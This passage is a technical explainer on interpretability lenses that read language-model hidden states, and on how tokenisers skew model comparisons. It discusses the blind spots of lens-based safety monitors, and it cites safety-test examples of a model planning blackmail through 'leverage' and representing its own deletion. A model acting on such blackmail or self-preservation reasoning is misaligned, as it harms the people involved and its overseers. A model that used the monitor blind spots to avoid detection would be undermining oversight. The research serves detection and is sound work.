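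A concept can go unread when the model represents it with a word other than the label. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long", so the English words were part of the computation. Huang and Wang read each concept through a set of tokens instead of its name alone, and their swaps generally had stronger effects with larger sets.

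Even a word that has its own token can be a poor match for the model's representation. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries in prompts about capitals, languages and the like, the answer changed to match in 42 of 48 cases. For number words it did so in none of 48, and these words were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. They suggest that either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its representation of "three" does not line up with the direction of the token "three".

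A word may be missing because the lens fails at that layer. The readable range differs a lot between models. Gong and colleagues used general properties of the lens, before looking at any test results, to put the range at layers 4 to 29 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layers 34 to 75 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. A missing word at layer 20 would be informative in the first model and nearly meaningless in the second. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that the lens cannot read. In GPT-2 small, where the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer, a missing word would mean little at any depth.

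Gong and colleagues' method for reading multi-token names found the right concept 15 to 24 percentage points more often when they built it on the R-lens, a variant meant to read early layers better, than when they built it on the J-lens. The models and prompts were the same, so the J-lens version must have missed some readable concepts.

A model can use a concept even when the concept's label doesn't appear in the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model the same passage after two different questions. When asked for the next word, the model continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared at several points in the passage. Likewise, no numbers appeared in the lens when a model had to break lines at the right width, but they did when it had to report the width.

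Even when a concept appears in the lens's output, the lens misses most of it. The team took the vector that a model forms when asked to talk about a concept and rebuilt as much of it as possible from 16 token directions, which captured only 6% to 7% of its variance. But that small part had most of the influence on which concept the model named. Swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the team swapped the rest of the vector. The lens therefore seems to read the part of a concept that the model is ready to put into words, and a probe may find the rest.

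**The model does not represent the concept.** This is the hardest cause to establish, because it is what remains when the other checks find nothing. A correct answer doesn't rule this cause out. Gong and colleagues warn that a model may solve a multi-hop prompt without forming the intermediate concept the researcher had in mind.

Wording can decide the matter. They put 1,518 of their prompts into three forms that asked for the same facts, and checked how often the first token of the concept's name reached the J-lens's top ten at any layer in the readable range:

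| Model | Question | Description first | Explicit retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 52% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3% | 19% | 11% |

Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B may not consistently form the concept under these prompts. The best wording for one model was the worst for another, so a researcher should try several wordings before concluding that a concept is missing.

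### What this means for monitoring

Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens for flagging transcripts for review because it takes little compute. They do not claim that it is sufficient for monitoring, partly because a plan whose key concept has no single-token name may not show up clearly, even if the model represents it. A harmful habit could also become so well practised that the model carries it out without any nameable concept, as it does with line breaking.

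The blackmail transcript is a fairly mild case, because "black" and "ext" appeared. But an automated monitor with "blackmail" on its list would either drop the word or, if its software keeps the first piece, raise an alarm whenever the model represents the colour black. A better list would also include single-token words for what blackmail involves, such as "leverage" and "manipulation". Gurnee and colleagues saw both in the lens during their safety tests, before the model's output showed its strategy.

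This remedy works best for old and common kinds of wrongdoing, because there are many everyday words for them. Tokenisers give single tokens to frequent strings, so recent technical concepts, including many in AI safety, are more likely to have only compound names. "Prompt injection" is one such concept, and it was readable only because both its halves are ordinary words.

An auditor can measure this gap by counting how many concepts on a list have a usable single-token name. If 28 of 40 do, coverage is 70%. If the lens detects a readable concept 80% of the time, and plans are equally likely to involve any concept on the list, the monitor catches at most 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of plans, unless someone recognises the other concepts from fragments of their names. The auditor should publish the 12 unread concepts next to any clean result, because the lens could not have flagged them.

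## Reading concepts whose names take several tokens

If 12 of an auditor's 40 concepts have no single-token name, the auditor can still read them in several ways. The methods that need the least compute reuse scores the lens already provides, and those that need the most train a second model to write out what a hidden state contains. The J-lens itself is hard to extend to these concepts. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model writes a long name one token at a time, so the calculation would have to sample the first tokens before it could measure anything about the whole name.

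### Scoring the pieces

The simplest way to score a name that takes several tokens is to use only its first token, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gong and colleagues' split-word test showed that this is imprecise, and they also ran a harder version of the test. They let five models propose names that might fit a prompt, kept the prompts where the right name was among the proposals, and ranked that name against the other proposals and the whole vocabulary. Using the first token's direction, the right name reached the top ten for 40% to 64% of these prompts, depending on the model. Using the average of the remaining tokens, it reached the top ten for only 17% to 22%. The test somewhat understates the first-token result, because names with the same first token tie and ties counted against the method.

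First-token scoring works well when the first token rarely begins anything else. The count described earlier for false friends can measure this. If "Hawai" is followed by "i" in 98 of 100 occurrences, its score is nearly as good as a score for "Hawaii".

Averaging all the pieces costs nothing either, but the results in the previous section suggest that it is seldom worth using.

### The template lens

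The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced alongside the J-lens, gives each name on a list its own direction, built from hidden states collected when the model is about to write that name.

1. Claude writes short passages that lead up to the name and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style and never contain the name.
2. The model under study reads the passages. The researcher averages the hidden states at the last position of each, which gives a mean μ_w for the name w at every layer.
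3. The researcher subtracts μ, the average over all names, and corrects for how much hidden states vary anyway.

The result is the template

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ).

The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the hidden state varies across the passages, and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse is called whitening. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable.

Suppose in the toy model the average hidden state before "ice cream" differs from the overall average by (2, 1). Across all passages, the hidden state's first number has a variance of 4, its second has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. Ignoring λ, the template is (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The second number shifts by less, but it also varies much less across passages, so its shift is better evidence that "ice cream" is coming. To read a hidden state, the researcher takes its dot product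 with each template, without using the unembedding matrix. The swap method from the previous section also works with templates.

At first sight the template has little to do with the J-lens, since it comes from averages and the J-lens from nudges. Stein's lemma, a result in statistics, connects them. If x follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a smooth function, then

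E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)],

where E means the average and ∇g is the sensitivity of g to a nudge in x. Let x be the hidden state and g(x) the probability that the model writes w next. The left side is then the average effect of a nudge on that probability, which is roughly what the J-lens measures for a single-token word. On the right, weighting each hidden state by the probability of w gives P(w)(μ_w − μ), where P(w) is how often w comes next overall. Apart from that constant and λ, the right side is the template.

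The lemma is easy to check in one dimension. If x has variance 4 and the probability g(x) rises by 0.03 per unit of x, the average of g(x)(x − μ) is 0.03 × 4 = 0.12, and dividing by the variance recovers the slope of 0.03.

The lemma's conditions don't hold exactly, because hidden states are not normally distributed and the next word depends on more than one hidden state. A template may therefore pick up whatever tends to accompany a word, such as the subject of the passages that Claude wrote.

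On the blackmail transcript, where the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", the template lens showed "blackmail". On the photosynthesis prompt, it ranked the full word first. It also remained as accurate when names were longer, as the previous section reported.

Gurnee and colleagues describe several faults in the template lens. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate steps. This is unsurprising, because every template comes from moments when the word was about to appear. The template lens is also less reliable than the J-lens in the last layer. When the model's next word was on the list, that word's template ranked in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words ranked high on many transcripts where they made no sense, so the team deleted them from the list.

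The biggest limitation is that someone must choose the names in advance. Gurnee and colleagues used about 12,700 common words. Gong and colleagues built a bank of 38,400 names from WordNet, with 200 passages for each name, or about 7.7 million in total. But the bank contained only 25.7% of the concepts in their test prompts, and its first 12,800 names contained 10.8%. Over a third of the test concepts were people, places or organisations, which a dictionary probably covers less well than ordinary words.

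The bank took 20 to 30 hours of computing on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Writing the passages cost another $1,500 to $2,000, or four or five cents a name. At that rate, templates for an auditor's 12 unread concepts would cost well under a dollar, though Σ and μ still have to come from a much broader set of passages. The model page *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has a ready-made list of 13,174 words and phrases for Qwen3.6-27B, including "New Zealand" and "what this means". Another page, *Template lens*, has a list of 175 words for deception on the same model.

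### The oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues' second extension, the oracle lens, removes the fixed list and uses two extra models. The reconstructor learns from existing templates to turn any phrase into a direction. The oracle takes in a hidden state and writes a short list of phrases. Reinforcement learning rewards the oracle when a weighted sum of its phrases' directions, with no negative weights, comes close to the hidden state.

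Suppose the toy hidden state is (2, 1) and the oracle proposes phrases with the directions (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Weights of 1, 1 and 0 rebuild the hidden state exactly, so the first two phrases describe it and the third contributes nothing.

The team built the lens for Claude Haiku 4.5, where its phrases explained on average 31% of the whitened variance (the variance after rescaling so that every direction varies equally). Each reading in their examples consists of ten four-token phrases. At an innocuous token in an email's sign-off in the blackmail transcript, these included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". On a piece of faulty code, they included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug.

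At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the upcoming text. At line breaks, full stops and similar boundaries, they often comment on the situation instead. At the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The continuations sampled from the model at that position were only ordinary text, such as "2 hours ago". Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the hidden states themselves, because the training rewarded only reconstruction. This explanation seems plausible, but the examples are hand-picked, and two of the nine panels show the best of five attempts.

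The main drawback is the amount of compute needed for training. From trial runs of a public version, Gong and colleagues estimate that training an oracle lens for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B takes 2,000 to 4,000 A100-hours. They assume that each further layer needs its own training, but this may be too pessimistic, since one of the models on the page for a public version, *Oracle Lens*, reads every fourth layer from 20 to 60. The versions on that page explain 17% to 19% of the whitened variance. A separate attempt, *Oracle Lens (AO)*, went from 12.0% to 15.5% with reinforcement learning. Outside Anthropic, the method has so far explained about half as much variance as the original, on a different model.

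### How Concept Lens works

Concept Lens, by Gong and colleagues, also works without a fixed list, but it doesn't require training an extra model. The model under study generates candidate names, and a separate calculation then checks each name against the hidden state.

1. Take the top 100 tokens of a lens reading as possible first tokens. Search ranks 1 to 20, 21 to 50 and 51 to 100 separately, with up to 20 tokens from each range, so that lower-ranked tokens also get a chance.
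2. Show the model the original text, a statement that it will think of a concept while reading, and one of these tokens. The model completes the name. After "black" it might write "hole".
3. Follow the most probable completions up to a total of four tokens, remove duplicates, and keep at most 25 names per layer.

The second stage builds a vector for each name. It relies on a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that a concept a model has been told to keep in mind stays readable while it processes unrelated text, as in the citrus fruit example. The researcher puts the name into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember it, followed by the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." The vector comes from the hidden states h_t at positions t in that sentence:

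v_C = Σ α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t).

Here μ_t is the average hidden state at the same position over 300 ordinary single-token words. Subtracting it removes everything to do with Paris. The weights α_t add up to 1 and are larger at the positions where those 300 words' vectors best match their own J-lens directions.

The last step scores the name C against the hidden state h:

score(C) = m · unit(norm(J v_C)) · norm(J h),

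where "unit" rescales a vector to length 1. Each vocabulary token w competes with the score m · unit(u_w) · norm(J h), so names and single tokens appear in one ranking. The constant m is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the order.

In the toy model without J and the norm step, the hidden state (2, 1) gives "good" a score of 2 and "film" a score of 1. If the vector for "good film" points along (1, 1), rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.71, 0.71) and a score of 2.12. The phrase ranks above both of its words because its score combines both coordinates of the hidden state.

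The vector comes from one layer, such as layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, but the researcher may want to read layer 20. The method then looks for the vector v′ at layer 20 whose effect on the final layer is most similar:

v′ = the v that minimises ‖J₂₀ v − J₂₇ v_C‖² + λ‖v‖².

The penalty λ keeps vectors from becoming huge in directions the final layer hardly responds to. At Gong and colleagues' setting, a direction with average squared strength keeps 99% of its effect, and one with a hundredth of that squared strength keeps half.

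All of this also works with the R-lens in place of the J-lens. The R-lens uses the same reading formula, but when computing how a nudge spreads, it treats some factors inside each layer as constants, such as the one that rescales the hidden state.

### How well Concept Lens reads

Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 clozes, sentences with the last word missing, which GPT-5.5 wrote in 1,200 pairs. Each cloze describes a concept without naming it and asks for a fact about it. The paired cloze asks for the same kind of fact about a different concept. Every concept has a name of two to four tokens in all five models. A reading counts as a success if the name is in the top ten at any layer in the model's readable range. The figures are percentages of clozes:

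| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens | Concept Lens with J-lens, right name supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 | 91.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 | 83.3 |
| Average | 36.6 | 54.5 | 21.7 | 89.0 |

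Most failures happen because the first stage doesn't propose the right name. With the J-lens, the right name was among the candidates for 43.5% of clozes on average and reached the top ten for 36.6%, which is 84% of the clozes where it was a candidate. The template lens also succeeds on 84% of the clozes whose concept is in its bank (21.7 out of 25.7), so its lower overall score is due more to its fixed list than to the quality of its directions.

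When Gong and colleagues gave both methods the correct name, the template lens averaged 74% and Concept Lens averaged 89%. This comparison favours Concept Lens, because the correct name competed with at most 25 proposed names there and with 38,400 other names in the template bank. In both methods it also competed with the vocabulary.

Prompt wording affects these results too. On the three reworded versions from the previous section, Concept Lens with the J-lens found the concept in Qwen3 14B for only 0.3% to 4.2% of prompts.

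Gong and colleagues also checked that the derived vectors represent whole names. In the split-word test, the vector built from the two pieces pointed to the original word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for the first piece or the average. The vectors also separated names with the same first token better than averaging did, ranking both names correctly for 19 to 26 of the 37 pairs described earlier, depending on the model. The split-word result is impressive, but the test used only common words.

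### Does the score depend on the hidden state?

The candidate names come partly from the text, so Concept Lens might just be a complicated way of asking the model what the text is about. Gong and colleagues tested this possibility in several ways.

They first removed the lens clue and let the model propose names from the cloze alone. This found the right name less often than starting from the R-lens's tokens on four models, but more often on Qwen3.6 27B (61.7% against 43.0%). The text was evidently enough to suggest many of the names, as one would expect from sentences written to identify a concept.

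They then tested the scoring stage on its own. For each pair of clozes, they kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced one cloze's hidden state with its partner's. The share of correct names in the top ten fell from 60–87% to 0.7–10.1%. A score that depended only on the names would not have changed, so this is good evidence that the scoring stage uses the hidden state.

Concept Lens does less well when compared with the model's own probabilities. Gong and colleagues took names that the model had proposed and ranked them either by Concept Lens's score, using the R-lens, or by the probability the model gave each name as a continuation. Ranking by the score put the right name in the top ten 28 points more often on Llama 3.1 8B and 14 points more often on Gemma 3 12B, but only 2 to 4 points more often on the other three models. The comparison also favoured the score, which could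 use the best of many layers, while the probability was a single number.

This matters little for clozes, because the text and the hidden state point to the same concept. Auditors care about cases where the two differ, and the paper gives a few examples. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two versions of a puzzle. The top concept was "contradiction between the statements" for the version that contained a contradiction and "youngest person" for the consistent one. In another example, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when it was sincere. A larger test of this kind would be more useful than more clozes.

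The swapped hidden states give a rough estimate of how often false alarms occur. Suppose an auditor skips the proposal stage and scores the 12 unread concepts directly, and each wrongly reaches the top ten 4% of the time, about the middle of the range above. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a given position is 1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39%. The true rate on ordinary text could well be lower, because the swapped prompts asked for the same kind of fact, but nobody has measured it, so the auditor should do so on harmless transcripts before setting a threshold.

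### Swapping whole names

Gong and colleagues also used the vectors to change the model's answers. If v_C and v_D are the vectors for the two concepts in a pair, rescaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · v_C) v_C + β v_D.

It removes the old concept from the last 12 positions of the prompt and adds the new one at the last n positions, where n is the number of tokens in the new name. The strength β is the amount of v_D in the hidden state when the model reads the partner cloze, so the researchers didn't tune β to get the result they wanted.

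A swap succeeded if the partner's answer entered the model's ten most likely answers and the original answer left them. Swaps succeeded in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with 1% to 10% for templates and about 1% for random directions. Removing the old concept without adding the new one almost never worked. This is decent evidence that the vectors correspond to something the model uses, although this criterion is easier to meet than changing the model's final answer.

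The poor result for templates is odd, because Gurnee and colleagues found that template swaps worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens. The two teams used different models and editing formulas, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. The swap figures are therefore weak evidence that templates are worse in general.

### What Concept Lens costs

If a J-lens is already available, calibrating Concept Lens on Qwen3.6-27B takes at most 0.1 A100-hours for all 52 layers that Gong and colleagues read. Each reading then takes 4.4 seconds, compared with 0.56 for the template lens, because Concept Lens has to build vectors for new names every time. Reading every position in a 1,000-token transcript separately would take 73 minutes with Concept Lens and 9 with the template lens. It would be faster to run the J-lens everywhere and use Concept Lens only at positions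 that look suspicious.

The fast version of the code also rounds numbers in a different order from the slow one, which occasionally changes which candidates the search keeps. The two versions gave the same top answer in 91% to 95% of cases on the three smaller models.

Gong and colleagues compared Concept Lens with the public oracle lens on the same hidden states from layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B. The right name appeared among ten outputs for 1.1% of clozes with the J-lens version of Concept Lens, 2.8% with the R-lens version and 2.2% with the oracle lens. All three rates are low because concepts become readable in that model mainly around layers 50 to 60, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

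### Methods that write free text

Other methods have a language model describe the hidden state in free text instead of producing a ranking. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, copy a hidden state into a placeholder in a new prompt, such as a question about what the state contains, and the model continues the text. This needs no training if the describing model is a copy of the model under study. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describing model to answer questions about hidden states. None of these methods requires guessing the concept in advance.

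The difficulty is in knowing where the sentence came from. Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT on six sets of factual questions, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. As a baseline, they gave an untrained copy of the describing model the input text and the question, without any hidden states. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
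|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The scoring was generous to Patchscopes, which got one attempt for each layer of the describing model and was counted as correct if any attempt was right.

Li and colleagues then tested whether LIT could be relying on input text recovered from the hidden states. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's hidden states and gave only the reconstruction to an untrained copy of Llama, which averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. A describing model could therefore do well by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. When they gave the describing model knowledge that the model under study lacked, it tended to answer from that knowledge.

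These results show that a high score on this kind of benchmark is no evidence that free-text methods read anything beyond the text, though they don't rule it out. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list the same problem for models that answer questions about hidden states, along with vague and invented answers. They improved the training in four ways but report only marginal gains in what the models could do.

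### Checking a description by reconstruction

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model writes a description of a hidden state, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recreate the hidden state from the description alone, which provides a built-in check on the description. The first model's reward is the negative mean squared error between the original and recreated hidden states. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the Qwen3-8B baseline gets supervised training, then 500 rounds of reinforcement learning with 256 hidden states per round.

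A good reconstruction shows that a description is related to the hidden state, but a description can identify a hidden state without giving accurate information about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same hidden states.

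The training data may also encourage paraphrase. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the supervised stage trains both models on Claude's summaries of the preceding text. A model that starts out summarising can probably earn a decent reward by continuing to do so, because hidden states contain a lot of information about the text.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the oracle lens is less likely than an NLA to produce false details. An NLA's two models train together, so the reconstructor can learn to use false details that the describing model happens to include. The oracle lens instead uses a reconstructor that is fixed in advance and limited to weighted sums of directions, which makes its reconstructions much less complete.

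A cleaner test uses information that the text doesn't contain. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. NLAs trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. But if the transcripts include the hints, a good guesser could also infer the word from the text.

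Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this problem by subtracting the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's and describing only the difference. If both models are given the same text, most of the information from that text should cancel. The descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the models, and further training on such differences improved the result on models not used in that training. This is the best evidence here that free-text methods can report something beyond the input, though the method requires access to the original model.

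An auditor without the original model can still propose a name for a concept and check it separately. Concept Lens's scoring stage doesn't depend on where the name came from, so it can score a phrase from Patchscopes, an NLA or a colleague's guess. If the phrase scores no higher on the suspicious hidden state than on harmless ones, the auditor should treat it as a guess from the text.

### Which method to use

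The preparation costs below are for Qwen3.6-27B and leave out the J-lens itself.

| Method | Preparation | When to use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | None | The first piece rarely begins other words | Cannot tell "black hole" from "blackmail" |
| Average of the pieces | None | Seldom | Ignores the order of the pieces |
| Patchscopes or SelfIE | Little or none | To collect candidate phrases quickly | May reflect the text or the describing model's own knowledge |
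| Concept Lens, scoring stage only | 0.1 A100-hours | There is a list of concepts to look for | Nobody has measured false alarms on ordinary text |
| Full Concept Lens | 0.1 A100-hours | A few suspicious positions and no list | Often fails to propose the right name |
| Template lens | 20 to 30 A100-hours and up to $2,000 for 38,400 names | The same list at very many positions | Tends to skip to the final answer |
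| Oracle lens | Roughly 2,000 to 4,000 A100-hours for one layer | Long study of one model, with no list | Leaves most of the hidden state unexplained |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two language models | Open-ended exploration, or comparing a model with its original | A description can identify a hidden state without being true |

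## Comparing models whose tokenisers differ

An auditor choosing between two models may want to know which represents more of a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and sabotage. If the auditor runs the same label words through both models, a gap between the two scores may come from the tokenisers rather than from a difference in what the models represent. Each model's tokeniser determines which of those words have a row in the unembedding matrix and how many other tokens compete with them.

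### How the same list changes from model to model

The first difference is which words pass the single-token test. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives the example of "Togo", which the version of BERT that keeps capital letters splits into "To" and "go", while the lower-case version has one token for it. Of the names of 194 UN member countries, the version with capitals splits 32% and the lower-case version 27%. RoBERTa, which has a different tokeniser, splits 88%.

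The RoBERTa figure is probably too high. By the same researchers' count, RoBERTa has no single token for any answer in a set of facts about which instruments musicians play, which would presumably rule out even "piano". RoBERTa's tokeniser, like GPT-2's, attaches the preceding space to a word, so the researchers may have counted only the forms without the space. If so, part of the gap between BERT and RoBERTa comes from leaving out that space.

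The second difference is the number of tokens a label word is ranked against. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens and Gemma-2-2B has 256,000, so the top ten is 0.03% of the vocabulary in Llama 2 and 0.004% in Gemma-2-2B. Vocabulary size alone exaggerates this difference, because many of the extra tokens, such as eighteenth-century spellings, rarely compete with an English label word like "fake". *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a matrix, to list the 20 tokens that score highest on each direction of the unembedding matrix. The most tightly grouped list held punctuation and words such as "and" in GPT-OSS-120B, English in pre-nineteenth-century spelling in Gemma-2-2B, and Korean characters in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

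A word list can mean different things in two models even when they share a tokeniser. Miyashita compared the matrices of base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Gemma-2-2B's matrix hardly changed, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B several directions that had favoured brackets and punctuation came to favour words from Turkish, Korean and English. Anyone comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should therefore check whether the matrix changed, and could read both versions through the same matrix to see if the result holds.

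### Three designs and one invented example

Auditors commonly set up the comparison in one of three ways. The first gives each model its own list of all the concepts it has a single-token name for. The second uses one shared list, limited to names that are single tokens in all the models. The third keeps the full list and counts a concept as missed whenever a model has no single-token name for it.

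Suppose the full list has 100 concepts. Model A has single-token names for 80 of them and model B for 50, and the two models share 45 of these names.

| Design | Model A finds | Model B finds | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own list | 48 of 80 (60%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | B |
| Shared list | 36 of 45 (80%) | 32 of 45 (71%) | A |
| Full list | 48 of 100 (48%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | A |

B scores higher when each model is tested on its own list because B's list is easier. A's list has 35 names beyond the 45 shared ones, and A succeeds on only 12 of them (34%). The 35 extra names could be rarer words that only A's tokeniser keeps whole. B's list has just five names beyond the shared ones, so B has few chances to fail. A model's score on its own list therefore measures how often a reading succeeds when the lens has a word to score, but it can be lower because the model's vocabulary covers more concepts.

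The shared list tests both models on the same concepts but drops 55 others. The remaining words tend to be common, as in Gong and colleagues' split-word test, which used only words that are single tokens in all five models. The sample is also small. The two models might disagree on as few as four concepts, with A finding all four. If the models were equally good, four disagreements would still all favour the same model one time in eight. If they disagree on more concepts, A's lead of four is even weaker evidence that it is better.

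A shared list also depends on which other models are in the study. Suppose the auditor adds a model C, whose tokeniser splits 15 of the 45 names, so the list shrinks to 30. If A had found 14 of the 15 removed concepts and B only 8, B now leads by 24 to 22, although neither A nor B has changed.

Newer kinds of tokeniser could shrink the shared list to almost nothing. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, compared tokenisation methods in 18 languages. One method, the H-Net, learns where to split text while it learns to predict it, and its tokens overlapped very little with ordinary vocabularies. H-Nets also model text as bytes, so a lens could probably score only bytes. The H-Nets in this study had about 3 million parameters, and larger ones may split text differently.

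The full list measures how many concepts a monitor would catch, which is what the auditor needs to know in practice. It can also show how much of the gap comes from the names. A leads by 13 concepts, four from the shared list (36 against 32) and nine from concepts that only one of the models can name (12 against 3). So more than two thirds of A's lead depends on its tokeniser. The lead still matters, because B's monitor would miss those concepts, but it doesn't show that A represents them and B does not.

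### LAMA and the multi-token tests that followed

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced LAMA, a test of what language models know. LAMA turns facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and a model passes an item if it ranks the right word first.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* compared six models. ELMo had about 800,000 tokens and BERT about 30,000, and the right answer is harder to rank first among more tokens, so each model could choose only from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared. Every answer had to be a single token, because predicting several requires extra settings, such as a correction for length, that would obscure the models' knowledge. On the largest set of facts, BERT-large was right 32.3% of the time, the better version of ELMo 7.1%,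 and a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer to each type of question 22.0%.

The restriction to common candidates is worth copying for a lens. If the auditor ranks each label word against the same few thousand words in both models, vocabulary size no longer affects the rank. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021), which deals with multilingual models, makes the related objection that ranking over each model's own vocabulary is unfair across languages.

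Later studies have also used the other two designs. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) gave each model its own list, keeping only the questions whose answer is one token for that model. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) kept the full list, including long answers such as "Ball Aerospace & Technologies". It did so because failing on long answers is one of a model's limits, and because people filling in missing facts don't know in advance how long the answers are. An auditor likewise doesn't know in advance what a harmful plan will be about.

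Tests with longer answers showed how selective LAMA had been. In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) report that more than 75% of the facts in Wikidata, the database that was LAMA's main source, have answers of several tokens. They tested multilingual models in 23 languages. With the simplest way of filling several blanks, the multilingual version of BERT was right on 22.4% of single-token answers and 5.6% of longer ones in English, and on 9.6% and 2.2% in Chinese. More elaborate searches raised accuracy on longer answers to 11.1% in English and 6.7% in Chinese, but lowered it on single-token ones.

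Much of the difficulty was choosing the answer's length. When Jiang and colleagues told the model how many tokens to fill in, accuracy rose by 75% on average across the languages. So a low score on long answers partly measures the search procedure, which Petroni and colleagues had wanted to avoid measuring.

*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) argues that limiting answers to words in every model's vocabulary makes a test easier, because such words are very frequent and tend to name well-known things. LAMA's geography answers are often countries or large cities, while an unrestricted test also includes small villages. On the same 40 types of fact, OPT-13b scored 52.9% on LAMA and 24.0% on KAMEL. Answer length explains only part of this drop, because KAMEL also has questions with several right answers and leaves out many answers that the model could copy from the question. The paper also found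 that LAMA's "single-token" answers average 2.87 tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser, so many of them are not single tokens for that family of models.

Comparing models on a shared list of tokens did not settle whether a gap came from the tokeniser or the model, and the explanations below are all guesses. *CoLAKE* (2020) used about 18,000 shared tokens and still found BERT far ahead of RoBERTa, which it attributes to RoBERTa's larger, byte-based vocabulary. Multilingual BERT also beat a newer model, XLM-R. *Enhancing Multilingual Language Model with Massive Multilingual Knowledge Triples* (2021) suggests that this may be because XLM-R has a larger vocabulary (250,000 tokens against 120,000) and was not trained on Wikipedia. Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that XLM-R's training made it worse at telling individual names apart.

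Wiland and colleagues' test, BEAR, avoids the single-token rule by scoring whole sentences. It puts each candidate into a sentence such as "The capital of Uganda is ___", sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence, and picks the candidate with the highest total. In their example, Kampala gets −6.2 and Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, although the second name is much longer.

Adding the log-probabilities of a word's pieces works better than averaging them, because averaging favours words split into more pieces. Suppose a model gives "gift" a probability of 0.1, and gives the three pieces of "souvenir" 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99, since the later pieces are easy to guess from the first. "Souvenir" then has a probability of about 0.005, twenty times lower than "gift". But its mean log-probability is −1.77, which is higher than the −2.30 for "gift".

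On BEAR, the gap between BERT and RoBERTa nearly closed. The larger RoBERTa scored 21.5% and the larger BERT 19.9%, while the smaller RoBERTa scored 16.4% and the smaller BERT 18.4%. The two XLM-R models stayed near the bottom at 14.3% and 11.4%, compared with 4.7% for guessing. These results are consistent with the tokeniser having lowered RoBERTa's earlier scores and with a real weakness in XLM-R. But BEAR also uses better-known facts, and LAMA's obscure Wikipedia entries probably helped BERT, so the gap may have closed because the facts changed rather than the scoring.

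A lens cannot score sentences this way because it reads one hidden state at a time, but BEAR's method is still useful alongside one. If two models do equally well on whole names at the output but differ when read through label words, the auditor should suspect the tokeniser or the lens before the models.

### Ideas that Qwen can name in one Chinese token

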